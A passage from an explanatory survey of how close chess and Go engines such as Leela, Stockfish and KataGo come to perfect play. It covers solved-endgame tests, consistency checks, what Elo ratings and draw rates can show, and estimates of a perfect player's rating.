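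They compared a strong network with one from early in training, and ran each both without search and with 400 visits per move. Without search, Leela simply plays the move to which the network gives the highest probability. With 400 visits, the strong network made no mistakes in any three-piece ending. The six four-piece endings contain 20.6 million test positions between them, and adding up the mistakes gives these error rates:

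| Network | Without search | With 400 visits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network with search made 714 mistakes, about one per 29,000 positions. More than half of them came in endings where each side has a king and a pawn. It made none in endings with a rook on each side.

Error rates can also differ between won and drawn positions. In endings with a queen against a rook, the strong network without search erred in 2% of drawn positions but only 0.15% of won ones. Draws are rare in this ending, so an average over all its positions would barely reflect the weakness. With a search of 1,600 visits, the error rate in the drawn positions fell to about 0.001%.

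Haque and colleagues also measured how far ahead a program would have to look to see why a move is right. For a won position, they used the number of single moves until checkmate with best play. For a drawn position, they used the longest checkmate that could follow a losing move. The raw network sometimes blundered even when checkmate was close. With 400 visits, mistakes remained only when checkmate was far away. The raw network also made mistakes more often at distances that few positions share. Such positions may be rare in its training games too, but the researchers did not check this.

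### When a small search makes the move worse

Search usually corrected the network's mistakes, but in some positions it replaced a correct move with a wrong one. Haque and colleagues describe one such position, where pushing a pawn wins and a king move only draws. The network gives the pawn move a probability of 35.6% and the king move 34.8%, so without search Leela plays the winning move.

Search also uses the network's estimate of the result, and here that estimate is misleading. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), the network scores the position at 0.146 after the king move and 0.105 after the pawn move. The search therefore concentrates on the king move, and Leela chooses it with 400, 800 and 1,600 visits. At around 2,200 visits the search is deep enough to find the win, and from 2,700 visits onwards Leela plays the pawn move again.

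In another position, both the network and the search chose a king move that only drew, and Leela needed about 12,000 visits to switch to a winning one. A deeper search found a correct move in every case of this kind that Haque and colleagues examined.

### Comparing Leela with Stockfish

Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Leela with Stockfish in seventeen endings with three to five pieces. For the five-piece endings they used a random 1% of positions. In most of their tests neither program searched. Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. The overall figures are close, but the difficulty varied widely between endings:

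| Ending (White's pieces first, kings omitted) | Correct result | Stockfish mistakes | Leela mistakes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Queen against rook | Draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | Draw | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | Win | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Rook against pawn | Draw | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Rook against pawn | Win | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | Draw | 0.5% | 3.4% |

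This is weak evidence about which program plays endings better. Stockfish's network is small and fast because the program normally examines huge numbers of positions with it, so testing without search removes the program's main strength. The researchers also set both programs to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's strength setting allowed. Haque (2021) notes that Stockfish sometimes picks weaker moves on purpose at reduced levels, so some of its mistakes may be deliberate.

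When Sadmine and colleagues allowed up to 400 visits in four of the harder four-piece tests, both programs made far fewer mistakes, and Leela remained the more accurate. Their study did not test search on the five-piece endings, so it doesn't show whether search would fix the errors with bishop and knight against pawn.

They were most concerned by Stockfish's play with queen and rook against a lone pawn. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the won positions that Stockfish misplayed, compared with 57.5% of the positions it played correctly. A human would usually just take an attacked pawn. From their counts, Stockfish erred about five times as often when the pawn was under attack, but in only about 0.4% of those positions.

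Haque and colleagues also tested Leela on another five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen. They found that drawn positions were much harder for it than won ones and that search again helped a great deal. But Husna and Müller write that some five-piece endings remain far too hard for even the strongest network with a deep search.

### Solving Go endgames region by region

Go has no comparable tablebases because the board does not empty as the game goes on. But late in a game, many stones can no longer be captured, and they divide the remaining contested points into separate regions. In the 1990s Martin Müller developed decomposition search, which solves such positions exactly by treating each region as a separate small game.

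*Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) describes the method. The program first identifies the stones it can prove safe and the territory they enclose, then searches each remaining region separately. The search has to include sequences in which one player moves several times in a row, because the opponent may be playing elsewhere. The program then works backwards from the final local scores to calculate what each player can gain by moving first in the region.

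Searching each region separately greatly reduces the work. If ten regions each have 100 possible local positions, the whole board has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations, while the separate searches cover only 1,000 positions in total.

The program then compares how much each available move improves the player's position, a quantity known as the move's incentive. Suppose two regions remain, and whoever plays first gains 3 points in one and 2 points in the other. The two possible orders give the player to move:

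larger region first: 3 − 2 = +1

smaller region first: 2 − 3 = −1

The wrong order loses two points, which is enough to decide a close game. Real regions often contain follow-up moves, so the program can't always rank one incentive above another. When it can't, it searches the whole board, but only through the moves that could still be best. It can solve puzzles with solutions more than 60 moves long.

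### KataGo against the exact solver

Husna and Müller used this solver to test KataGo. They began with 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. Berlekamp and Wolfe had checked by hand that the regions were independent. So that a computer could solve the problems, Husna and Müller used modified versions with the same regional values but clearly safe stones between the regions.

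The solver then played nine of the modified problems to the end against itself, which produced the 126 "perfect games" positions. Another 371 positions came from simplified versions of C.11, a problem with 29 regions. The table shows the share of correct moves, averaged over five runs because KataGo does not always choose the same move:

| Test positions | Weak network, no search | Strong network, no search | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, 100 visits |
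|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| 126 "perfect games" positions | 78.4% | 94.3% | 84.0% | 98.3% |
| 371 simplified C.11 positions | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

On the 22 original problems, the strong network did better without search than the weak network did with 100 visits. Each problem is worth 4.5 percentage points, so the small differences between the original and modified versions mean little.

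KataGo repeatedly had trouble with long corridors, where several moves have almost the same value, and often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. In one modified problem, the strong network gave a losing move a probability 49 percentage points higher than it gave the only winning move.

KataGo was also much better at finding a winning move than at finding the move with the highest incentive. In the simplified C.11 positions that had a single highest incentive, the strong network with 100 visits always chose a move that preserved the correct result, but chose the one with the highest incentive only 73.8% of the time. A player who can't tell the highest-incentive move from the others is more likely to go wrong in positions where only that move wins.

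KataGo lost 11 of its 120 matches against the solver. The starting positions all come from nine lines of play, so a few repeated weaknesses may explain the losses. KataGo won all 333 matches from the simplified C.11 positions. It never found the best move in one of those positions, but Black was to move and already losing, so the mistake could not change the winner.

### Problem C.3

Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. With the weak network, KataGo kept improving but solved only about 60% of the original and modified problems at the highest setting. With the strong network, its success rate rose at first and then fell.

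Problem C.3 shows how a deep search can settle on a losing move. White's only winning move is K1. The strong network gives it a probability of 10%, and gives three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. As the search continues, the losing move J13 drops from an early favourite to the least promising option. K1 improves for a while and then falls back. F11, another losing move that started with a low probability, rises to the top. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further visits go to F11, and KataGo still has not found K1 after more than 200,000.

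The search fails because it puts White's chance of winning at roughly 30% to 34% after any of the moves, although the true chance is 100% after K1 and zero after the others. With estimates this close, small errors can decide which move gets the most visits. The search also stops well before the end of the game in most lines, so it rarely reaches the final half-point that would show the difference.

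The modified version of C.11 has the opposite problem, because KataGo rates both winning and losing moves as likely wins. KataGo first favours losing moves, switches to a winning move at about 1,600 visits, and later changes to a different losing move. A tester who stopped the search while KataGo favoured the winning move would mark the position as solved, even though KataGo never separated the winning moves from the losing ones.

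These cases do not show that more search generally makes KataGo weaker. With only 22 problems in the set, two more failures would lower its success rate by nine percentage points. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo finds the right move mostly by chance in several of these endgames, and chance alone could also make the success rate fluctuate.

### How well the test positions represent real games

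The Go problems are not completely artificial. Husna recounts that Berlekamp set up a plausible endgame and beat a leading Japanese professional from it, then switched colours and beat him again. But the problems are unusually unforgiving, because White leads by the smallest possible margin and many regions are worth almost the same. KataGo's 73.6% therefore probably understates how well it plays ordinary endgames.

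The 98.3% figure for the "perfect games" positions doesn't describe ordinary play either, because all the solver's test positions have to divide into independent regions. In a real game, fights in different parts of the board often affect each other, and the study doesn't show how often KataGo errs in those fights.

The chess tests have a different bias. They give unlikely positions as much weight as common ones, and cover only endings with five pieces or fewer. A program could play all of these endings perfectly and still lose a game because of an error in the opening. The tests also used older programs, including versions of Leela from 2021 and 2022, Stockfish 15.1, and a KataGo network from 2022, so these figures may overstate the error rates of current versions.

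### Finding contradictions without exact answers

Most positions in real chess games have too many pieces for a tablebase. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests programs on such positions by comparing two evaluations that should agree. If the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

The simplest check uses a position where the player has only one legal move. Playing it can't change the result under perfect play, so the evaluations before and after should match. The evaluation also shouldn't change if a tester swaps the two sides' positions and the player to move, or rotates or reflects the board in a position without pawns or castling. Finally, a tester can play the move the program recommends, which should leave the evaluation about the same if the move is as good as the program estimates.

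The size of a contradiction gives a lower bound on the error. If a program gives two equivalent positions the evaluations a and b, and their true value is v, then:

|a − v| + |b − v| ≥ |a − b|

So at least one evaluation is wrong by half the difference or more. Fluri and colleagues applied the checks to Leela with 400 visits, again on a scale from −1 to 1, where a difference of 0.5 is half the distance from a draw to a win:

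| Check | Positions | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, occurring in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. The move was a blunder that let White force a quick attack on the king, and Leela's estimate fell to 0% after it was played. In many other cases, correcting the evaluation might not change the chosen move, so the contradiction rates don't measure how often Leela picks a wrong move.

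The results here also depend on which positions are tested. The rotation test used randomly generated positions in which each side had four pieces, not counting kings and pawns. Such positions are rare in master games. Fluri and colleagues found more contradictions when they searched for them with a program that repeatedly altered the positions with the largest differences. With Leela at 1,600 visits, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions from the search. Stockfish also failed every type of check, but its evaluations use a different scale, so the sizes of its contradictions cannot be compared directly with Leela's.

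A program can pass all these checks and still be badly wrong. For example, a program that rated every position as a draw would always be consistent. The checks also miss any mistake that a program makes in both versions of a position. If KataGo rated the winning move in C.3 equally low after a tester rotated the board, its two evaluations would agree, and only the exact solution would reveal the error.

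## Reading Elo ratings and draw rates in chess

Tests on solved positions cover only a small part of chess, so most claims about how close programs are to perfect play are based on whole games between programs. Testers summarise these games as ratings and draw rates. Both depend heavily on which programs played each other and which opening positions they started from.

### What an Elo rating measures

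The Elo system converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 50%, a 100-point lead raises it to 64%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%.

The formula uses only the rating difference D, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change none of the predictions. Someone therefore has to choose a reference point. In *VLTC Stockfish testing*, Pohl (2026) sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 points and measures all other ratings relative to it. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no realistic human-style rating exists for programs this far beyond human players.

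*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* describes a rating as a measure of skill within a given pool of players, and the same program can have very different ratings in different pools. Stockfish 18 is rated 3875 on Pohl's list. The volunteer testing group CCRL keeps separate lists for two chess variants with shuffled starting positions, and Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one and 3829 on the other. The program Reckless is 8 points ahead of Stockfish on the first CCRL list and 7 points behind on the second, both within the margins of error. Ratings also depend on the software used to calculate them. According to a contributor to *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls*, the software that CCRL uses puts the top programs much closer together than Pohl's does.

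An Elo rating has no absolute meaning. The strong KataGo network that Husna and Müller tested on Go endgames has a self-play rating of about 13,489, and the weak one about 7,098. Taken literally, the 6,391-point gap means that the weak network would score about one point in ten quadrillion games. Nobody could play that many games, so the gap must be the sum of many smaller gaps between networks of intermediate strength. The strong network's rating is more than three times Stockfish's, yet with 100 visits the network chose a losing move in about a quarter of the original endgame problems.

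### When one number per player is not enough

Suppose A scores 75% against B, B scores 75% against C, and C scores 75% against A. In the Elo formula, a score of 75% corresponds to a lead of 191 points, so A should be 191 points above B and 382 above C. But C's score against A implies that C should be 191 points above A. The best fit gives all three the same rating, which wrongly predicts a score of 50% in every match.

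Elo ratings can predict the wrong scores even when everyone agrees on the ranking. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) uses the example of rock-paper-scissors without paper, where rock is always the better choice. One player always chooses rock, a second chooses rock half the time, and a third always chooses scissors. The first scores 75% against the second, who scores 75% against the third. Adding the two rating gaps predicts that the first will score 90% against the third, but the actual score is 100%. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) proposes giving each player two numbers instead of one. This can represent cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but it no longer gives a simple ranking.

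Chess programs may show a mild form of the same problem. Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in the 2026 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Reckless had qualified ahead of Leela Chess Zero, but Leela had scored between 41.5 and 48 when it lost the six previous finals to Stockfish, as Uri Blass points out in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). Leela also scored 50% against Stockfish in the 2026 qualifying division, though Blass disregards this because there were so few games. All three programs changed between seasons, so these scores are only weak evidence that Leela does better against Stockfish than its overall results would predict.

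### How draws shrink rating gaps

If 98% of games end in draws and the stronger program wins all the others, it scores 0.98 × ½ + 0.02 = 51%. The rating gap is then:

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.51 / 0.49) ≈ 7 points

This is the largest gap that two programs can show at that draw rate. For any share of draws d, the limit is 400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d):

| Draws | Stronger side's score if it wins the rest | Rating gap |
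|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |
| 99.8% | 50.1% | 0.7 |

A program that never loses can have almost the same Elo rating as one that loses every fiftieth game. Small differences in strength also take many games to detect. If two equally strong programs play a 100-game match and draw 98 games, a given program will win both decisive games a quarter of the time.

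In top-level correspondence chess, the rating formula has overestimated how well higher-rated players score. Players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use chess programs. Its formula used a constant of 640 instead of the standard 400, so it already predicted a smaller advantage for the higher-rated player than standard Elo does. Gray (2021), in *Congress proposal 2021-031 Alteration to Appendix 1*, compared the formula with 1,585 games from 2015 to 2018 in which a player rated above 2450 met an opponent whose rating differed by about 100 points. The formula predicted that the higher-rated players would win 282 more games than they lost. They won only 94 more, which is what the formula would predict for a gap of about 33 points.

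Strong players lost rating points because they could not win as often as the formula required. The number of players rated above 2600 fell from 80 in 2005 to 20 in 2019. This almost certainly did not mean worse play, since the programs they relied on became much stronger over the same period. Gray proposed doubling the constant for strong players. The ICCF's services director agreed that the system had a problem but opposed this solution, partly because no expert had reviewed the statistics.

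### Current draw rates

Published draw rates for chess range from less than half to 100%, depending on the conditions:

| Games | Conditions | Draws |
|---|---|---:|
| CCRL blitz list, 2026 | 2,782 programs of all strengths, 2 minutes plus 1 second per move | 45.9% |
| Stockfish 17.1 on the CCRL blitz list | Opponents about 80 points weaker on average | 74.0% |
| TCEC final, 2025 | Stockfish against Leela, over four hours per game, unbalanced openings | 47% |
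| Pohl's Stockfish tests, 2026 | 30 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, unbalanced openings | 63.4% |
| Uski's shorter test, 2025 | Two Stockfish versions, 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move, no opening book | 98% |
| Uski's longer test, 2025 | The same versions, 120 seconds plus 1.2 per move, no opening book | 100% |

The first figure comes from CCRL (2026) and covers nearly two million games, many between weak or badly matched programs. The TCEC figure comes from My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). The same blog reported 52% draws in the previous final.

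The last two rows come from a small test that Uski posted on the TalkChess forum, *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2* (2025). He played 100 games at each time limit and announced that chess was solved. The change from 98 draws to 100 could easily be luck, because two programs with a true draw rate of 98% would still draw all 100 games about 13% of the time. Even 100 draws in 100 games is compatible with a true rate of decisive games of up to about 3%.

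Draws in correspondence chess have become more common over the decades. In a table from the American correspondence league CCLA, the draw rate rose from 25.9% in the first world championship (1950–1953) to 43.3% in the tenth, 67.6% in the twentieth and 93.4% in the thirtieth (2017–2019).

The draw rate fell to 87.5% in the 32nd championship, but most of the 17 decisive games had little to do with the quality of play. The last-placed player lost 13 of them and, according to The Spectator, seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The Spectator counts only one of the other four as an ordinary win. The 33rd championship, which ended in August 2025 with ten players sharing the title, had 126 draws and 10 wins. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) attributes all 10 wins to the death of one of the players, Aleksandr Dronov.

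In the following year's report, Tani (2026) writes that 54% of the games in the 34th championship had finished, all of them draws. The final draw rate may be slightly below 100%, because players can agree to a draw quickly, while a game that someone is trying to win may go on for much longer.

### Why organisers use unbalanced openings

When nearly every game is a draw, a match takes a very long time to show which of two programs is stronger. So organisers now often start games from positions in which White already has a clear advantage. The programs play each opening twice, swapping colours, so that both get the better side equally often.

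Pohl builds the most widely used collection, called Unbalanced Human Openings (UHO), from games between humans with ratings of at least 2300. He cuts each game off after six or eight moves and has the program Komodo Dragon evaluate the position. In Pohl's *UHO 2022 Openings released* (2022), he recommends openings in which Komodo Dragon puts White ahead by 1.10 to 1.19 pawns. He tested them with 1,000-game matches between Stockfish 14.1 and Komodo Dragon 2.6:

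| Openings (eight moves) | Draws | Stockfish wins | Stockfish losses | Rating gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 90 | 13 | 27 |
| White ahead by 1.10–1.19 | 57.5% | 340 | 85 | 91 |
| White ahead by 1.30–1.39 | 42.1% | 416 | 163 | 91 |
| White ahead by 1.50–1.59 | 27.1% | 456 | 273 | 65 |

The programs and time limit are the same in every row, but the measured gap more than triples between the first row and the second. Near the border between a draw and a win, a small mistake is more likely to change the result. If White's advantage is too large, both programs win with White and the pair of games ends 1–1, which separates them no better than two draws. Kappe warns in *UHO Draw Death?* that these 1–1 pairs are becoming more common as the top programs improve.

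Even among ordinary openings, Pohl found gaps from 14 to 38 points, depending on the collection. Each set of openings produces its own Elo difference, so there is no single "real" one, though a contributor to *Balanced opening lines or advantageous opening lines?* complains that UHO does not show it. Larry Kaufman, one of Komodo's developers, warned in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021) that if some testers use unbalanced openings and others don't, a top program's rating will depend largely on how many games it played from each kind.

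Draw rates from unbalanced openings also can't show how close the programs are to perfect play. If half the openings in a match were theoretically won for White, two perfect players would draw only half their games. In Pohl's 2026 tests, White won 36.5% of 27,000 games and Black won 39 games, or 0.1%. Some of White's wins probably came from starting positions that were already lost for Black.

### Finding mistakes in paired games

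Pairs of games with reversed colours do provide a lower bound on a program's mistakes, even when nobody knows whether the opening is won or drawn. If perfect play from the opening gives White a score of v, a perfect player scores at least v with White and at least 1 − v with Black:

minimum score from the pair = v + (1 − v) = 1

A perfect player would therefore score at least 50 points in a 100-game match, whatever the openings. Leela scored 41.5 against Stockfish in the 2025 TCEC final, so it lost at least 8.5 points through its own mistakes. The true loss could be much larger, because Stockfish may have failed to exploit some of Leela's mistakes or made others in return. Stockfish scored more than 50 points, so the same comparison gives no minimum for the points it lost through mistakes.

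These mistakes don't prove that Leela would fall short of perfect play in a normal game. If chess is a draw, a program can play optimally from the usual starting position without entering the difficult openings that the TCEC organisers choose. The match shows that Leela makes mistakes when defending or attacking in such positions, but not whether an opponent could force it into one.

### From nearly all draws to nearly perfect play

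*Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) argues that chess is a draw and that a strong enough player can always force one. No opponent could beat that player, so ratings would stop rising at some point, which Friedel guesses is around 4000. If chess is a draw, this is true of a perfect player, but it is harder to justify inferring that a program is nearly perfect because it draws nearly all its games.

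Nobody has proved that chess is a draw. If White could force a win, every draw would contain at least one mistake by White, so a draw rate of 100% would mean a mistake in every game. The history of correspondence chess makes a forced win unlikely. If one existed, White should have won more often as play improved, but White's share of wins fell from 43.5% in the first world championship to 4.4% in the thirtieth. These figures don't rule out a forced win that is far too deep for current programs to find.

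Even if chess is a draw, a drawn game may contain mistakes that the opponent missed. Suppose that each player makes a losing mistake in a small fraction e of games and that the opponent exploits it with probability c. Then:

share of games with a winner ≈ 2 × e × c

When 2% of games have a winner, e × c is 1%. The same 98% draw rate could mean that each player makes a losing mistake in 1% of games and opponents exploit every one, or that each player makes one in 10% of games and opponents exploit only a tenth of them.

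Closely related programs are likely to miss each other's mistakes. Uski's two programs were Stockfish 17.1 and a later development version, so a misjudgement that leads one into a lost position may also stop the other from seeing the win. The same concern applies to the correspondence championships. Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, joked that the 17 players were 17 versions of Stockfish. Blass replied that they probably check every move with Stockfish but sometimes choose a different move that also draws. One game from that final ended by repetition after 15 moves, so it barely tested either player.

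In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, describes an earlier game in which the programs of the time recommended that White castle on move 21. This kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn ending. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an ending that he describes as winning, though the programs could not search far enough ahead to recognise it. If he is right, castling would have turned a win into a draw. Two programs following that line would have drawn, and the game would have looked like evidence of good play.

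### Evidence from different programs and human analysis

Jef Kaan, replying to Uski on the forum, agrees that draws between programs don't strictly prove anything about perfect play. He argues that the evidence becomes overwhelming when combined with decades of improvement in the programs and the results of correspondence chess. (He calls this an ultra-weak solution, but that would require a proof.)

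Some of this evidence does not depend on Stockfish playing itself. Stockfish and Komodo Dragon, which have separate developers, drew about 90% of their games from ordinary openings in Pohl's 2022 matches, even with only five minutes per game plus three seconds per move. Correspondence players add human judgement and far more time. They also have a strong reason to look for their opponents' mistakes, since a single win could have decided the 33rd championship. The Spectator reports that Edwards spent thousands of hours trying and failing to win one game in the 32nd. His plan to push Black's pawns forward took dozens of moves of slow manoeuvring. He thought he could have completed it, but not within the 50 moves that the rules allow without a capture or pawn move.

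These results are good evidence that the strongest programs, given enough time and starting from ordinary openings, rarely make a losing mistake that other current programs or their users can find. They are weaker evidence about mistakes that all of these programs and users overlook. Edwards used newer programs to analyse his old correspondence games and found serious errors in almost all of them, including games he had been proud of. Future programs might find errors in today's draws too, although play was visibly less accurate in the older championships, where often more than half the games had a winner.

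A very high draw rate is also weak evidence about the worst case. Uski mentions reading about a player on an online chess server who used a 64-core computer and lost only 2 of 75,000 games. Kaan suspects that technical faults caused both losses. But if a player lost even one game without such a fault, an opponent who could repeat that game could keep winning.

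## Estimating the rating of a perfect chess player

Estimates of a perfect chess player's Elo rating range from below 3200 to about 25,000. For comparison, Stockfish 19 has 3905 points on Pohl's list, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882. Some of the spread in the estimates comes from uncertainty about chess, but much of it comes from people meaning different things by "perfect player".

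### Which perfect player

Suppose chess is a draw. A player is then optimal if it never makes a move that worsens the theoretical result. In most positions, several moves meet this condition, and an optimal player may choose any of them.

The simplest rule for a perfect player is to pick at random among the moves that preserve the best result it can force. Most of White's 20 possible first moves probably keep the draw, so this player would be as likely to push a rook's pawn one square as to occupy the centre. It would keep giving away small advantages until it was close to losing, and would then always find a move that still draws. It would never lose, but its opponents would seldom face a difficult choice. If it drew 98 of 100 games with Stockfish and won the other two, its rating would be only 7 points above Stockfish's.

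A perfect player's rating would also depend heavily on its opponents. If it played only grandmasters rated 2700 and scored 55%, its rating would be 2735. The same player could therefore have ratings more than 1,000 points apart in two separate pools.

A second perfect player could let Stockfish choose among the moves that keep the result. It would be as optimal as the random one and would probably win far more games, but its rating would depend on the version of Stockfish and its thinking time. Another rule is to choose the move that would score best if the opponent had a small chance of playing a random move each turn. This rule favours positions where mistakes are easy to make, and it doesn't depend on a particular engine.

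A best response is a strategy tailored to exploit the errors of a particular opponent's program. People who imagine a perfect player crushing Stockfish often have a best response in mind, but a best response need not be optimal, because it will include a losing move if the opponent will miss the refutation. The best response also differs for each opponent, so it has no single rating.

Leela Queen Odds, a version of Leela trained to beat humans while playing without its queen, is a real program of roughly this kind. It beats many strong players who would easily beat Stockfish if given the same advantage, although Stockfish is the better program in normal chess.

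Elo ratings can't represent these players consistently. A best response to Stockfish would score at least as well against Stockfish as the random perfect player does, and probably much better, so it would get the higher rating. But it could never score more than 50% against the random perfect player, and it would lose if it played an unsound move.

### Regan's ceiling

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and a strong chess player himself, avoids choosing between these players. In *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), notes for a seminar, he calls a strategy "top-class" if its expected score is at least 25% against every possible opponent. If chess is a draw, this means that its exploitability is at most a quarter of a point. Regan thinks it plausible that the best engines are already top-class on ordinary hardware, with two hours per game plus 30 seconds per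 move and a little randomness in their choice of moves. No opponent could then score more than 75% against them:

largest possible gap = 400 × log₁₀(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 191 points

Regan rounds this to 200 and concludes that nobody could be rated above the 3800s. He gives 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play. Because the definition covers every opponent, the ceiling also applies to best responses, at least if their ratings come from games against the engine in question.

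The whole estimate depends on the 25%, which an engine can reach by drawing half its games and losing the rest. That seems modest for a program that rarely loses. Regan's *Truth From Zero?* (2017) discusses the match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Stockfish scored 36% despite playing without its opening book and with settings that many people thought weakened it. But AlphaZero had learned to play chess in general, not to beat Stockfish. In Go, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker specifically against KataGo, and KataGo scored less than 3% against it. Draws make chess more forgiving, but the Go result shows that a program can be far stronger than humans without being top-class.

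Regan requires only slight randomness. The engine might choose randomly between equally good moves, but it would always play a move it rated a fifth of a pawn better than the others. An informed opponent could still steer it into a position where it rates a losing move well above the alternatives.

Peter Gerdes, commenting on the 2017 post, objects that a player with unlimited resources could simulate its opponents to look for positions where they go wrong. He also considers the possibility that chess is a forced win with no room for inaccuracy. An engine would then score against perfect play only in games where it had the winning colour and made no mistakes. To reach 25% overall, it would have to play half of those games perfectly. Gerdes accepts that 3600 might be a fair limit for engines that people could build, but not for perfect play.

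Regan's earlier estimates used the same argument with different premises. In *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012), he supposed that the world champion, Viswanathan Anand, could draw two games in a hundred against a perfect player. That is a score of 1%, which the Elo formula converts to a gap of 798 points. Adding this to Anand's rating of 2791 gives a ceiling of 3589. Regan gives 3500, probably because he used the official conversion table, which differs from the formula at extreme scores. Anand would surely get those two draws against the random perfect player, but perhaps not against an opponent playing a best response to his own play.

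By 2017 Regan was assuming that a randomised Stockfish would score 10% to 15% against any opponent, which would put a perfect player at most 301 to 382 points above it. He added this gap to Stockfish's TCEC rating of 3226 to get a ceiling of 3500 to 3600. He describes the assumption as Stockfish drawing two or three games in every 20, but that would score only 5% to 7.5% and raise the ceiling to roughly 3660 to 3740.

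The choice of rating list matters just as much. CCRL rated a version of Stockfish at 3424, which would have put the 2017 ceiling between 3725 and 3806. Adding 191 to Pohl's rating of 3905 for Stockfish 19 gives 4096, already outside Regan's range. This doesn't refute Regan, because Pohl's scale isn't tied to human ratings. Regan considered the TCEC figures closer to the human scale.

*How strong are computer chess players* (2019) warns that human and computer ratings may be drifting apart because top players have little reason to play serious matches against engines. It suggests weakening some engines to fixed levels 200 points apart. Humans could play the lower levels and engines the higher ones, which would connect the two rating scales.

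### Extending a line to zero error

Regan has also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play from the moves themselves. The error of a move is the difference, in pawns, between an engine's scores for the best move and the move played. For *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), he had two engines analyse about 2.9 million positions from games between players of similar strength, rated from 1050 to 2800. Average error fell in an almost perfectly straight line as ratings rose. Extending the line to zero error gave a rating of at most 3200.

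Regan's first fitted line put perfect play at 3200. This was lower than the published ratings of the two engines doing the analysis, 3337 and 3354, which would make them better than perfect. Regan points out that the line fitted so well that he could have stopped there. Instead, he corrected for another pattern in the data. Players rated 2600 made average errors of 0.06 pawns in even positions but 0.12 when they were three quarters of a pawn ahead. Scaling down errors in unequal positions raised the estimate to about 3400.

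He has since repeated the exercise with newer data and other measures of perfection:

| Measure of perfect play | Year of estimate | Rating on the extended line |
|---|---:|---:|
| No average error, unscaled | 2016 | At most 3200 |
| No average error, scaled | 2016 | About 3400 |
| Always the engine's first choice | 2023 | About 5400 |
| Always one of the engine's top three moves | 2023 | About 4000 |
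| Always in the top three and within half a pawn of the best | 2023 | About 3900 |
| No average error, scaled (games from July to December 2024) | 2025 | 3193 |

The figure of 5400 is based on the assumption that a perfect player would always agree with the engine. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), Regan rejects this because the top engines agree with one another on only 75% to 80% of moves. His line relating rating to agreement rises from about −1000 at 0% to 5400 at 100%, or 64 points per percentage point, so agreement of 75% to 80% corresponds to ratings of 3800 to 4120. This range looks more reasonable, but it describes a player that agrees with one engine as often as other engines do, which isn't the same as playing perfectly.

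A reader of the 2016 post suggested that the zero-error figure, too, measures the analysing engine instead of perfect play. Regan partly agrees and describes the figure as perfect play "as judged by the engine". But he reports that stronger engines and deeper searches have generally lowered it, whereas it should have risen if it simply tracked the engine's strength.

Regan explains in his seminar notes why these lines can't settle the question. To analyse so many positions, he limits the engine's time and depth, and he estimates that it then plays at 3100 to 3200. He hasn't measured this formally, but in this mode the engine scored over 75% against a program rated about 2900, which puts it at 3091 or higher. He believes his data distinguish levels of skill up to about 3100 and that noise dominates above that. Every rating in the table is above 3100, and he says estimates that high need other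 evidence.

Regan's corrections can also be larger than his 500-point range for perfect play. For online blitz games between titled players, the zero-error line reached over 4600 on Chess.com's own rating scale. Regan suggests that this may correspond to about 3800, after allowing at least 200 points for the site's higher ratings and over 600 for the speed of the games.

### Extending a line to all draws

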